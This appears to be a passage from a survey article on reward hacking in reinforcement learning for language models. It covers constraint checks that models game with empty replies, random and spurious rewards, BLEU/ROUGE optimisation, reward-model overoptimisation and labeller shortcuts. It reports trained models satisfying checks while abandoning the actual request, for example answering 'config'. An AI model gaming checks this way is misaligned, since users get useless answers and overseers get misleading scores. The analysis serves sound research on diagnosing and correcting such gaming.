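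The gains seem to depend on the policy trying out its own responses, which is also how it finds the shortcuts. Pyatkin and colleagues also collected responses from five existing models, used the checks to sort them into passes and failures, and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. With the same training prompts, DPO reached 79.7% on IFEval and GRPO reached 89.7%. The existing models presumably wrote real answers most of the time, so DPO had few shortcuts to imitate, but it didn't improve on the starting model's IFEval score.

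### Adding a reward model's verdict

In the second version of their reward, Pyatkin and colleagues tried to restore the missing half of the prompt. A reward model trained on preferences gave each response a score S, and they adjusted the reward from the checks, V, as follows:

- V + 1 if V is above zero and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above zero and S is 7 or lower
- V if V is zero or lower

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score. A response still had to pass a check before it could get any reward for good writing.

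After 1,100 training steps, the AlpacaEval win rate was 31.6%, close to the 33.5% before training. The IFEval score was still five points higher than before, but the IFBench score was 30% instead of 44.6%, so most of the gain on that benchmark was lost.

The sizes of the bonuses may explain much of this. The reward model either adds 1 point or subtracts 0.5, a difference of 1.5 points. If passing every check adds 1 point, a well-written response that meets half the constraints scores 1.5, and a badly written one that meets them all scores 0.5. A smaller bonus might have kept more of the gain, though Pyatkin and colleagues leave the best combination to future work.

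### Five numbers and no explanation

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in five settings. In four, they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion or 4 billion parameters, each with and without written-out reasoning. In the fifth, they trained the Tülu 3 model that Pyatkin and colleagues had started from. The training set had about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated how well each response answered the request, from 1 to 10.

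On average, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in all five settings. The task in one test prompt was to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The starting model defined all four but left out the "!?!?". The trained model put "!?!?" in front of each term but defined none of them.

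Much larger models sometimes do the same. Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an explanation, and three language models acting as judges rated its response 9.33 on average. When the researchers also required the response to include exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This passed the check, but the judges gave it 2.00.

Among the leading models Yoon and colleagues tested, those with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality, though all of them answered well when given the request without the constraints. This is only a correlation across models that differ in many ways, possibly including the rewards they were trained on. Still, it affects how people choose models. According to Yoon and colleagues, the widely used comparison site Artificial Analysis measures instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone, so the response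 "No. 0 1 2 3 4," would count as a success.

Public checkpoints allow a closer comparison, because they show the same model before and after reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, gives these scores for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model:

| Stage of training | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 34.4% | 78.6% |
| After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 74.2% |
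| After 2,300 steps | 68.1% | 69.1% |

The two scores moved further in opposite directions as training continued. But the 7-billion-parameter version's IFBench score rose from 28.3% to 41.6%, and its AlpacaEval win rate rose slightly, from 50.6% to 52.1%. However, when Yoon and colleagues rated responses to IFBench prompts, they found higher constraint satisfaction and lower quality after reinforcement learning in all three pairs of Olmo 3 checkpoints they compared. This training also included other tasks, such as mathematics and programming, so these results can't show that the constraint checks caused the decline in quality. The five controlled runs are better evidence that they did.

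### Whether odd constraints make poor answers inevitable

One objection is that nobody could answer well under some of these constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a recipe for tiramisu that may not use any word twice, so the writer can use "the" and "and" only once each. A good recipe that obeys this rule will be worse than a good one written freely, and a cook who insisted on the rule would have to accept that.

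Constraints can also lower a model's accuracy even when its original solution already meets them. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took problems that a model had solved correctly and turned features of its solution, such as its length or a word it contained, into constraints. With five constraints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91% of the problems it had solved before, averaged over mathematics, programming and questions that need several facts. The other 20 models solved between 64% and 89% of theirs. In a separate test with required keywords, eight models met more than 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

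Part of that loss came from rewording the problems. Qi and colleagues also paraphrased the mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained versions, without adding any constraint. Averaged over the six models in that test, success fell from 100% to about 95% with the longer wording and to about 89% with the constraints. Rewording therefore accounts for roughly half of the drop. The other half suggests that constraints themselves reduce success, even in models not trained specially for the experiment.

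But meeting the constraints can't explain the whole decline in quality after training. On prompts where the model met the constraint both before and after training, Yoon and colleagues found that average quality fell by 1.26 points. The starting model had met the same constraints with higher-scoring responses, so the constraints did not force it to write worse ones. For example, one prompt asked what a piece of Python code does and said that no word should appear more than five times. The starting model explained the code in three sentences, passed the check and scored 7. After training, the model's whole response was "config", which also passed but scored 1.

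On prompts that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell further, by 2.05 points. The objection is probably partly right here, because the earlier responses had the advantage of ignoring the constraint.

The quality scores also make the trade-off look worse than it is, because the judges rated each response only as an answer to the request, without considering the constraint. One IFBench constraint reads "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests." A model that follows it would probably get a very low quality score, because it has to ignore the request. Another constraint tells the model to choose from a set of options and give no explanation, while the judges' instructions list depth and creativity among the things to reward. The fall of 1.26 points compares responses that followed the same constraints, which is another reason to trust it more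 than the overall fall.

Language models produced all of these quality scores and the AlpacaEval 2 results. In a similar comparison by Pyatkin and colleagues, GPT-4.1 also judged the responses from before training to be better. "Config" is clearly a poor explanation, but without human ratings it is hard to say whether people would find the average response a little or much worse after this training.

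### What the checks leave out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what goes wrong. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y a response. A good response should be probable given both the request and the constraints, and that probability is

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The first factor, p(c | y, x), is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which the checks measure. The second, p(y | x), is how probable the response would be if the user had made the request with no constraints. The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best. In logarithms, the best response is the one with the highest

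log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The reward from the checks contains only the first term. The single word "config" satisfies the constraint, but hardly anyone would expect it in reply to a request for an explanation, so the missing term would greatly lower its score.

The missing term can be estimated with the reference model, which most training setups already include. Yoon and colleagues gave it the request without the constraints and averaged the log probabilities it assigned to the response's tokens. For the smallest model, trained without written-out reasoning, this average fell from −1.50 to −5.91 during training on the checks, which means the typical probability of a token fell from about 22% to 0.3%.

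Yoon and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, which is to add the missing term to the reward. They gave any response that passed at least one check a bonus of 0.1 · exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the average log probability. Likelihood rose as intended, but quality fell even lower than with the checks alone. The trained model's responses averaged 1,677 tokens, more than three times as long as before, and were filled with repeated phrases. As in Gromadskii and colleagues' one-star reviews, repetition made the text easier to predict, which here raised the bonus, though only from roughly 0.02 to 0.05.

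Their own method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards likelihood only within a band. Before training, the reference model responds to every prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The researchers then calculate the average log probability of both responses given the request alone. The constrained response usually gets the lower value and sets the bottom of the band, and the free response sets the top. During training, the reward for a new response depends on where its own average falls:

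| Average log probability | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the band | r, the reward from the checks |
| Within the band | r + 0.1, if the response passed at least one check |
| Above the band | 0 |

A response below the band fits the request less well than what the model would have written before training, so it gets no bonus. A response above the band is more predictable than an answer written without the extra rule. This is suspicious because following an extra rule shouldn't make a response more predictable, so the response loses its whole reward, including the part from the checks.

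Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and quality slightly, from 4.51 to 4.59. Its gain in constraint satisfaction was a little under half of what training on the checks alone achieved. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred CALIF to the checks-only version in 78% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Yoon and colleagues also tested the models on three benchmarks that use language models to judge a wider range of instructions. CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, against 14 of 45 for training on the checks alone.

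They tested the parts of the method separately on the smallest model:

| Training | Constraints met | Quality | Average log probability | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks and a direct likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
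| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Removing the lower limit gives almost the same result as using the checks alone, so the lower limit provides most of the protection against empty answers. The upper limit prevents padding and repetition, which are a smaller problem.

Bonus sizes from 0.001 to 1 all preserved quality, perhaps because GRPO magnifies small reward differences within a group. If every response in a group passes the same checks and stays below the top of the band, their rewards differ only by the bonus, however small it is.

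CALIF depends on the reference model already answering requests well. It builds its band from that model's responses, so it mostly preserves their quality, which was below 5 out of 10 in these settings. Likelihood is also only a rough measure of quality. A confident false statement can be as probable as a true one, and an original answer may fall below the band.

### Why a stronger KL penalty is not enough

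The ordinary KL penalty also discourages responses that the reference model would rarely give, so a larger coefficient might seem to have the same effect. The main runs used a very weak coefficient, β = 0.001. At that value, a response that has become a million times as probable as under the reference model loses only 0.014 points, while passing all the checks earns 1.

Yoon and colleagues tried β values up to 0.05 on the smallest model. As β rose, quality recovered but the gain in constraint satisfaction nearly disappeared. At 0.05, quality was back at its original 3.98 and the model met 23.0% of the constraints, compared with 22.2% before training.

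The likely reason is that a model that usually breaks a rule has seldom written responses that follow it, so the penalty discourages those responses as well as the one-word replies. When a response is unfamiliar, CALIF keeps the reward from the checks and withholds only the bonus.

In theory, the penalty should work better than this. With a β of 0.05, the optimal policy raises the odds of a response that passes every check, relative to one that passes none, by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. But among responses that pass, "config" should be as rare relative to a proper explanation as it was before training. Training evidently ends up far from that optimum, at least on constraints it didn't cover.

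Shortening answers is probably the easiest way for training to raise the reward, because every extra word is another chance to break a rule. "Config" would also pass several other IFBench checks because it contains no spaces, has two consonants together, and has no neighbouring word that could start with the same letter. In the five training settings, the rules about individual words led to the largest gains in satisfaction, the largest falls in quality and a marked drop in length.

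### When the check is what the user wants

Some constraints are exactly what the user cares about. If another program is going to read the response, a single missing bracket in the JSON can make it useless, and a person would reject it just as a checker would. The same applies to a form that accepts at most 500 characters, or a survey tool that needs one of four fixed labels. A few lines of code can check these constraints more reliably than a person, who may miscount the characters or overlook the bracket. Such a check is therefore the right reward for these parts of a task, though it is still a toy reward for the response as a whole.

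Occasionally, the check covers the entire task. In one IFBench prompt, the model must count from 10 to 50 and print only the multiples of 7, and a program can confirm the complete answer. In another, it must list the starting dates of all the battles Napoleon fought, written as year, month and day. Code can check the date format, but invented dates would also pass.

The average used as the reward doesn't capture how much each constraint matters to the user. A response with the right language, length and tone but invalid JSON can still earn most of the reward, even though the program that needs the JSON can't use it. For a constraint like valid JSON, it would make more sense to give no reward unless the response passes, and then judge the rest of the response by other means.

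The constraints in training data often serve no purpose. Pyatkin and colleagues attach them to requests at random, avoiding only contradictory combinations, and concede that the constraints may seem contrived. Someone who asks for a product description that mentions "waterproof" presumably has a waterproof product to sell, but someone working out the price of flowers has no use for the word "shoulder". A prompt that demands it teaches a policy nothing about why a person would want a keyword or how to work one into a useful answer.

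Even when a constraint is sensible, checking it usually doesn't show whether the response is good. In one IFEval prompt, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requests the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. It passes, but the program checks only the length, so the wrong name, city and year would pass too.

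## Score gains from rewards that carry little information

Training on format checks can raise the reward while making answers worse. Some models also do better on a benchmark after training on a reward that carries almost no information about the task, or none. The improvement must then come from something other than information in the reward, such as a side effect of the algorithm or an ability the model already had. The same side effects can occur when the reward does measure something useful, so a higher score after training is weak evidence that the reward captured what mattered.

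### A constant reward in machine translation

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English system with a reward based on BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. BLEU on new text rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, BLEU rose to 30.72.

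Their algorithm, REINFORCE, makes each sampled token more probable in proportion to its reward. A constant reward therefore reinforces whatever the system samples, which is mostly what was already probable. In theory, these changes cancel out. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and another 10%. Sampling the more probable token increases its lead slightly, while sampling the other reduces the lead by nine times as much but happens one-ninth as often. But training visits any one context only a few times, so the less probable token is often never sampled there, and in most contexts the more probable token becomes even more probable.

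Choshen and colleagues call this the *peakiness effect*. After training on BLEU, the average entropy of the system's choices, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. They also doubted that the reward could have taught the system much. When the system's first choice of token was wrong, the right token was outside its top three about half the time. In simulations, 100,000 updates moved the right token into first place only if it had started second.

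*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) disputes this account. In experiments that adapted a system to a new kind of text, a constant reward made the output more peaked but worse. With a learning rate ten times smaller, BLEU rose by only 0.09 on average. Sharpening may help only when the system's first choices are already good, which is less likely on unfamiliar text. The original gain was also small, about 0.4 points.

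A constant reward does nothing in GRPO because it gives every response in a group an advantage of zero. The closest equivalent is a random reward.

### The format reward in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained its reasoning model on the equally weighted sum of two rule-based rewards. An accuracy reward checked the answer, and a format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between "think" tags. A pattern match that returns 1 or 0 is enough for the format check. The developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen these models exploited during large-scale training.

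If each rule is worth 1 point, a correct answer with the right format tags earns 2. A wrong answer with the tags earns 1, and so does a correct answer without them. The format reward soon stops mattering, because once every response in a group has the tags, they all get the same extra point and only accuracy affects the update.

The format reward is a reasonable addition because it makes the reasoning easy to separate from the answer. But training on the combined reward doesn't show what the format reward would do alone.

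### Random numbers and wrong answers

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on a format check and several other weak rewards. They used GRPO and changed only the reward between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the gains in percentage points, including those on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

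| Reward | A response earns 1 point if | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer is right | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 | – |
| Wrong answer | it matches a common answer known to be wrong | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Random | a virtual coin lands heads | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Format only | it puts something in the box meant for the answer | +13.8 | +10.3 |

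Rewarding responses by coin toss raised MATH-500 scores nearly three quarters as much as rewarding correct answers. It also raised them more than rewarding correct formatting, which at least depends on the response. The size of the gain is evidently a poor measure of how much the reward has to do with mathematics.

Shao and colleagues rewarded responses at random and got gains of 15 to 20 points even when each response had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a reward. They got no gains when the chance was zero.

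The result didn't carry over to other model families. OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse when trained with random, wrong-answer or format rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect was much smaller on AIME 2025, which was released after the model's training data cutoff. Rewarding correct answers worked clearly better on that test, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

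### Existing habits

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, although it cannot run the code and has to predict the output itself. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of responses containing code to 95.6%.

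If accuracy had stayed constant both for responses with code and for those without it, that shift alone would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain from random rewards. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, which fits the idea that training brought out a behavior useful to one family of models.

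Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding any response that contained the word "python". This improved the Qwen2.5-Math models' scores but did little for the other models. Someone who tested only Qwen2.5-Math might conclude that the word was a good measure of mathematical reasoning.

Code can't fully explain the gains, however. Restricting the format reward to responses without Python eliminated its gain, but the wrong-answer reward still raised MATH-500 scores under the same restriction. Wrong answers can be close to right ones, and reaching such a wrong answer may require mostly sound reasoning. Training may also have helped by reducing repetition.

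### Bias in the algorithm

A random reward is as likely to raise a response's probability as to lower it, so some other mechanism must produce any consistent change. Shao and colleagues suggested clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update. The limit is usually a 20% change in a token's probability. Once the probability has risen by more than that, only a below-average score still affects it, and once it has fallen by more than that, only an above-average score does.

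Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reasoning or Memorization?* why this favours tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 50% can reach both limits, at 40% and 60%. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, so it can reach only the lower limit, where clipping pushes it back up. Random rewards could therefore make likely tokens even more likely, much as in the translation experiment.

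Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the role of the algorithm directly. With random rewards, two algorithms that follow the true average reward more closely barely changed the mathematics score. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, but GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a separate test with two equally good options, GRPO gradually shifted the model towards the option it was more likely to choose at the start.

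*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that clipping is too rare to matter. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens in the paper's Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, and the paper calculates that the ordinary updates were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary updates are random and largely cancel out, while a small bias in one direction can build up.

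Their training runs are better evidence. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Shao and colleagues had found no reliable gain without clipping, although some of their unclipped runs also improved by chance. Both results suggest that a few runs are not enough to establish whether clipping causes the gains.

### Memorised answers

Wu and colleagues suggest that the scores rose because the model had already seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly.

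They then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained the model on those. Accurate rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards produced small, unstable changes at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memory explains all the gains on MATH-500, because the model may not use the same habits for long calculations as for competition problems.

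Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the model. As training on wrong answers continued, the correct MATH-500 answers became more predictable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the full text of the problems and answers became less so. Both became less predictable to Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues could also strengthen or weaken the effect by adjusting components in Qwen's middle layers. But they counted any problem that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorised. This partly assumes the conclusion, since better formatting or a switch to code could also turn a wrong answer into a right one.

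### Where the dispute stands

Some gains are harder to explain by contamination. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's output. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score fell sharply. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, possibly contaminated, did not gain as much, so contamination alone is not enough to produce the effect. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge signs of contamination in the models the Llama model was built from, so this comparison can't show that the effect occurs without contamination.

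They propose that strong models benefit because random rewards mislead them less. In a group of G responses with n correct ones, they calculate the expected damage as

n · (G − n) / G

With 16 responses, the damage is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if either 14 or two are correct, so the formula alone gives strong models no advantage over very weak ones. It measures how much useful signal the random reward loses, which may explain why accurate models are more stable but not why they improve.

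Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide the clearest evidence that these gains don't depend on memorised test problems. They trained intermediate versions of OLMo-2 and tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems. In one experiment, they trained an earlier and a slightly later version on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since nothing else varied, the difference must come from the models.

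Another experiment used random tokens in place of the training questions. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5%, but without it no run exceeded 23%. The best run overstates what random rewards can do, because picking it requires knowing the correct answers. Still, the contrast suggests that the instruction triggered a way of answering that training then made more reliable.

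Shao and colleagues first left the mechanism open, then named clipping bias in their revised version of February 2026. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), still called the dispute unresolved in October 2026. Each explanation may be right about different runs. Memorisation probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but it can't explain OLMo's gains on new problems. The main point of agreement is that the starting model matters a great deal. *Mirage or Method?* likewise concludes that such results depend on whether the model can already solve the task given several attempts.

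### Baselines, model families and fresh questions

The ICML 2026 summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using such rewards as a diagnostic control. An experimenter would train the same model for the same number of steps on random rewards and compare the result with the reward under study. On MATH-500, random rewards gain 21.4 points over the untrained model, while the format reward gains 13.8 and rewarding correct answers gains 29.1. The format reward is therefore 7.6 points below the random baseline, and rewarding correct answers is 7.7 points above it. Because scores can drift up or down in random-reward runs, the baseline needs several seeds.

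The same control would be useful when people or models judge the writing. In the length-only PPO runs, for example, it could have shown how much of the improvement did not come from the length reward.

The starting model also needs a fair test. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's standard chat template lowered the untrained model's score, so some of the apparent gain from training only made up for a bad prompt. Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text could raise the untrained model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which are easy to add.

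Researchers who test only one model family may mistake that family's tendencies for the effect of a reward. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods, one that rewards the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on other families. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen.

Finally, some test questions should be newer than the model. Freshly generated arithmetic guards best against memorisation, but it tests a narrow skill. New competition problems test a wider range of skills, but they guard against memorisation only until they enter the next model's training data.

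## Whether rewards learned from human choices do better

Training a reward model on human choices takes far more work than writing a few lines of code, so it ought to produce text that people like better. The longest record on this question comes from machine translation and summarisation, where researchers trained models on automatic scores well before learned reward models became common, and asked people to judge the results.

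### Overlap with a human version

BLEU, the reward in Choshen and colleagues' translation experiment, counts how many of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in a human translation of the same text. ROUGE does much the same for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

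Google's researchers trained on a close relative of BLEU in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so they used a variant called GLEU, which looks at every run of one to four words. Precision is the share of the output's runs that match the human translation, recall is the share of the human translation's runs that match the output, and GLEU is the smaller of the two. Suppose the human translation is "the cat sat on the mat", which contains 18 runs:

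| Output | Precision | Recall | GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the hat | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| the cat sat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| a cat was sitting on the mat | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

Any reader would accept the paraphrase, but it receives a slightly lower reward than the unfinished sentence and a much lower reward than the one that mentions a hat.

The researchers first trained an English-to-French system to imitate human translations, then refined it with reinforcement learning, which raised its BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16. People fluent in both languages rated 500 examples from 0 to 6, and the average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. An older system had scored 37.0 on BLEU and 3.87 with the raters, so the imitation-trained system had gained about 0.18 rating points over it per BLEU point. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have added about 0.14 rating points.

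The researchers gave three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was perhaps too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not measure what readers value. They couldn't tell which was right, but they left reinforcement learning out of their tests on Google's production data.

The damage was easier to see in summaries. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained three versions of a model on news articles, one by imitating human summaries, one by reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L, and one by both at once. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

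| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores got the worst ratings. Its summary of a motor-racing story scored 50 on ROUGE-1, about eight points more than the imitation model's, but trailed off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." A summary earns ROUGE-L points for having the right words in the right order, even if they don't form a sentence. When the researchers used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

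Adding imitation restored readability, presumably because it kept the model close to ordinary prose, as a KL penalty would. The combined model beat imitation alone by about 0.3 points on both ratings. That is a small difference on 100 articles, but it suggests that optimizing lightly for ROUGE can help.

*Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) reports a better result for designed rewards. Its reward combined a version of ROUGE that emphasises important words with a score for entailment (whether one text follows logically from another). People preferred the resulting summaries to an earlier model's on relevance and readability. But the models differed in more than the reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

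In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) checked 2,500 individual summaries and found that ROUGE could hardly identify the ones people liked. ROUGE had looked like a reasonable reward because its scores correlate well with human judgements of which summarisation *systems* are better. Averaging over a system's summaries cancels many of ROUGE's errors, but reinforcement learning uses each summary's score. Böhm and colleagues then learned a reward from human ratings. It matched people's judgements significantly better than ROUGE did, and the summarisers they trained on it received higher human ratings than the best existing systems.

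### A reward model for summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, trained reward models on them, and used PPO to tune models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summary to the poster's own in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate posters' summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, differences in length explained about a third of the gap in labellers' preferences between human feedback and imitation.

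"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" compared the learned reward with ROUGE using best-of-n sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of n summaries, instead of reinforcement learning. People then compared each selected summary with the one the original author wrote. Selecting by ROUGE improved quality at first, but quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than when selecting by the reward model.

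ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. It matched the labellers' preference about 57% of the time when both summaries came from imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when both came from a model trained on human feedback. The reward model matched their preference 62% of the time on those pairs.

Two further tests examined what the reward model had learned. In one, labellers made small edits to improve a summary. The larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. In the other, the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, a change like turning "she lied to him" into "he lied to her". The reward model chose the correct version 97.2% of the time. Such a reversal leaves length and vocabulary almost unchanged, so it would barely affect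 the summary's ROUGE-1 score.

The reward model still failed when policies were optimized too strongly against it. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of it, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and had people judge each one. As the penalty weakened, the summaries improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Gao and colleagues later found the same kind of curve using a simulated judge instead of people.

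### Labellers who preferred copying

A year earlier, Ziegler and colleagues had trained GPT-2 to summarise, using 60,000 choices of the best summary out of four. The model became what they call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 98% of the time on news articles and 71% of the time on Reddit posts. Labellers loved the results:

| Comparison | News | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model preferred to the human-written summary | 84% | 96% |
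| First three sentences preferred to the human-written summary | 89% | 97% |
| Tuned model preferred to the first three sentences | 40% | 45% |

After all that labelling, people liked the model's summaries slightly less than the output of a program that copies the opening of the article.

In its summary of the work, OpenAI disagrees with its labellers, describing the human-written summaries as accurate and better at conveying the overall message. It suspects that labellers in a hurry followed a simple rule: "if the summary copies, then select it." A programmer could write that rule in a few lines of code that search the article for each sentence of the summary, so the model may have learned something close to a toy reward from sixty thousand human choices.

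One advantage of copying is that copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries of each kind, 26 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained by imitation. ROUGE scored the imitation model higher, while labellers preferred the copying model 97% of the time. However quickly the labellers worked, their choices penalised falsehoods that ROUGE missed. But accuracy can't explain why they also rejected human-written summaries that the researchers considered accurate.

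Besides the low agreement within each group, Ziegler and colleagues measured how often researchers agreed with labellers. These are the rates at which two people picked the same option out of four:

| | Happiest continuation | Best Reddit summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and a hired labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two hired labellers | 38% | 46% |
| Random picks | 25% | 25% |

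The table comes from the paper's appendix. The main text rounds the researchers' agreement to about 60% and gives 38% as the agreement between researchers and labellers on sentiment, which is apparently the figure for two labellers. On summaries, labellers agreed with one another more than with the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a rule that the researchers did not. The researcher–labeller figures have a margin of five points either way, so this is only weak evidence of such a rule.

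Stiennon and colleagues tried to bring labellers into closer agreement with researchers by giving them detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and regularly telling them how they were doing. When choosing between two summaries, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Close supervision evidently helps, although it works by teaching labellers to judge as the researchers do.

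The new labellers still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. Stiennon and colleagues checked those ratings by hand and generally agreed with them. The reference summaries in the news dataset may be poor, in which case the 2019 labellers' judgement was better than the researchers who hired them thought.

### What raters miss

A fault can affect a rating only if the rater notices it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 texts for ten types of error while another group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. They used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score. Six types had an effect, and the other four were too rare to judge. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered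 it much less.

These scores cover more than any toy reward does, but their weights are questionable. A reader who relied on a product description or a set of instructions would presumably care more about a false statement than the weights reflect. This may be because people can spot a refusal in a second but need effort to check facts.

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether tone affects what people notice. They used hidden instructions to tell the models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way, and checked a subset of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers generally missed factual errors, and missed more when the text was assertive. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, though the researchers had found fewer.

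Ratings of assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. A reward model trained on such quality ratings could learn to reward confidence, and the policy could then raise its reward by sounding more confident. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, did sound more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. But this is only one model, and it differed from the others in other ways too. Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

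### Bold text, emojis and single words

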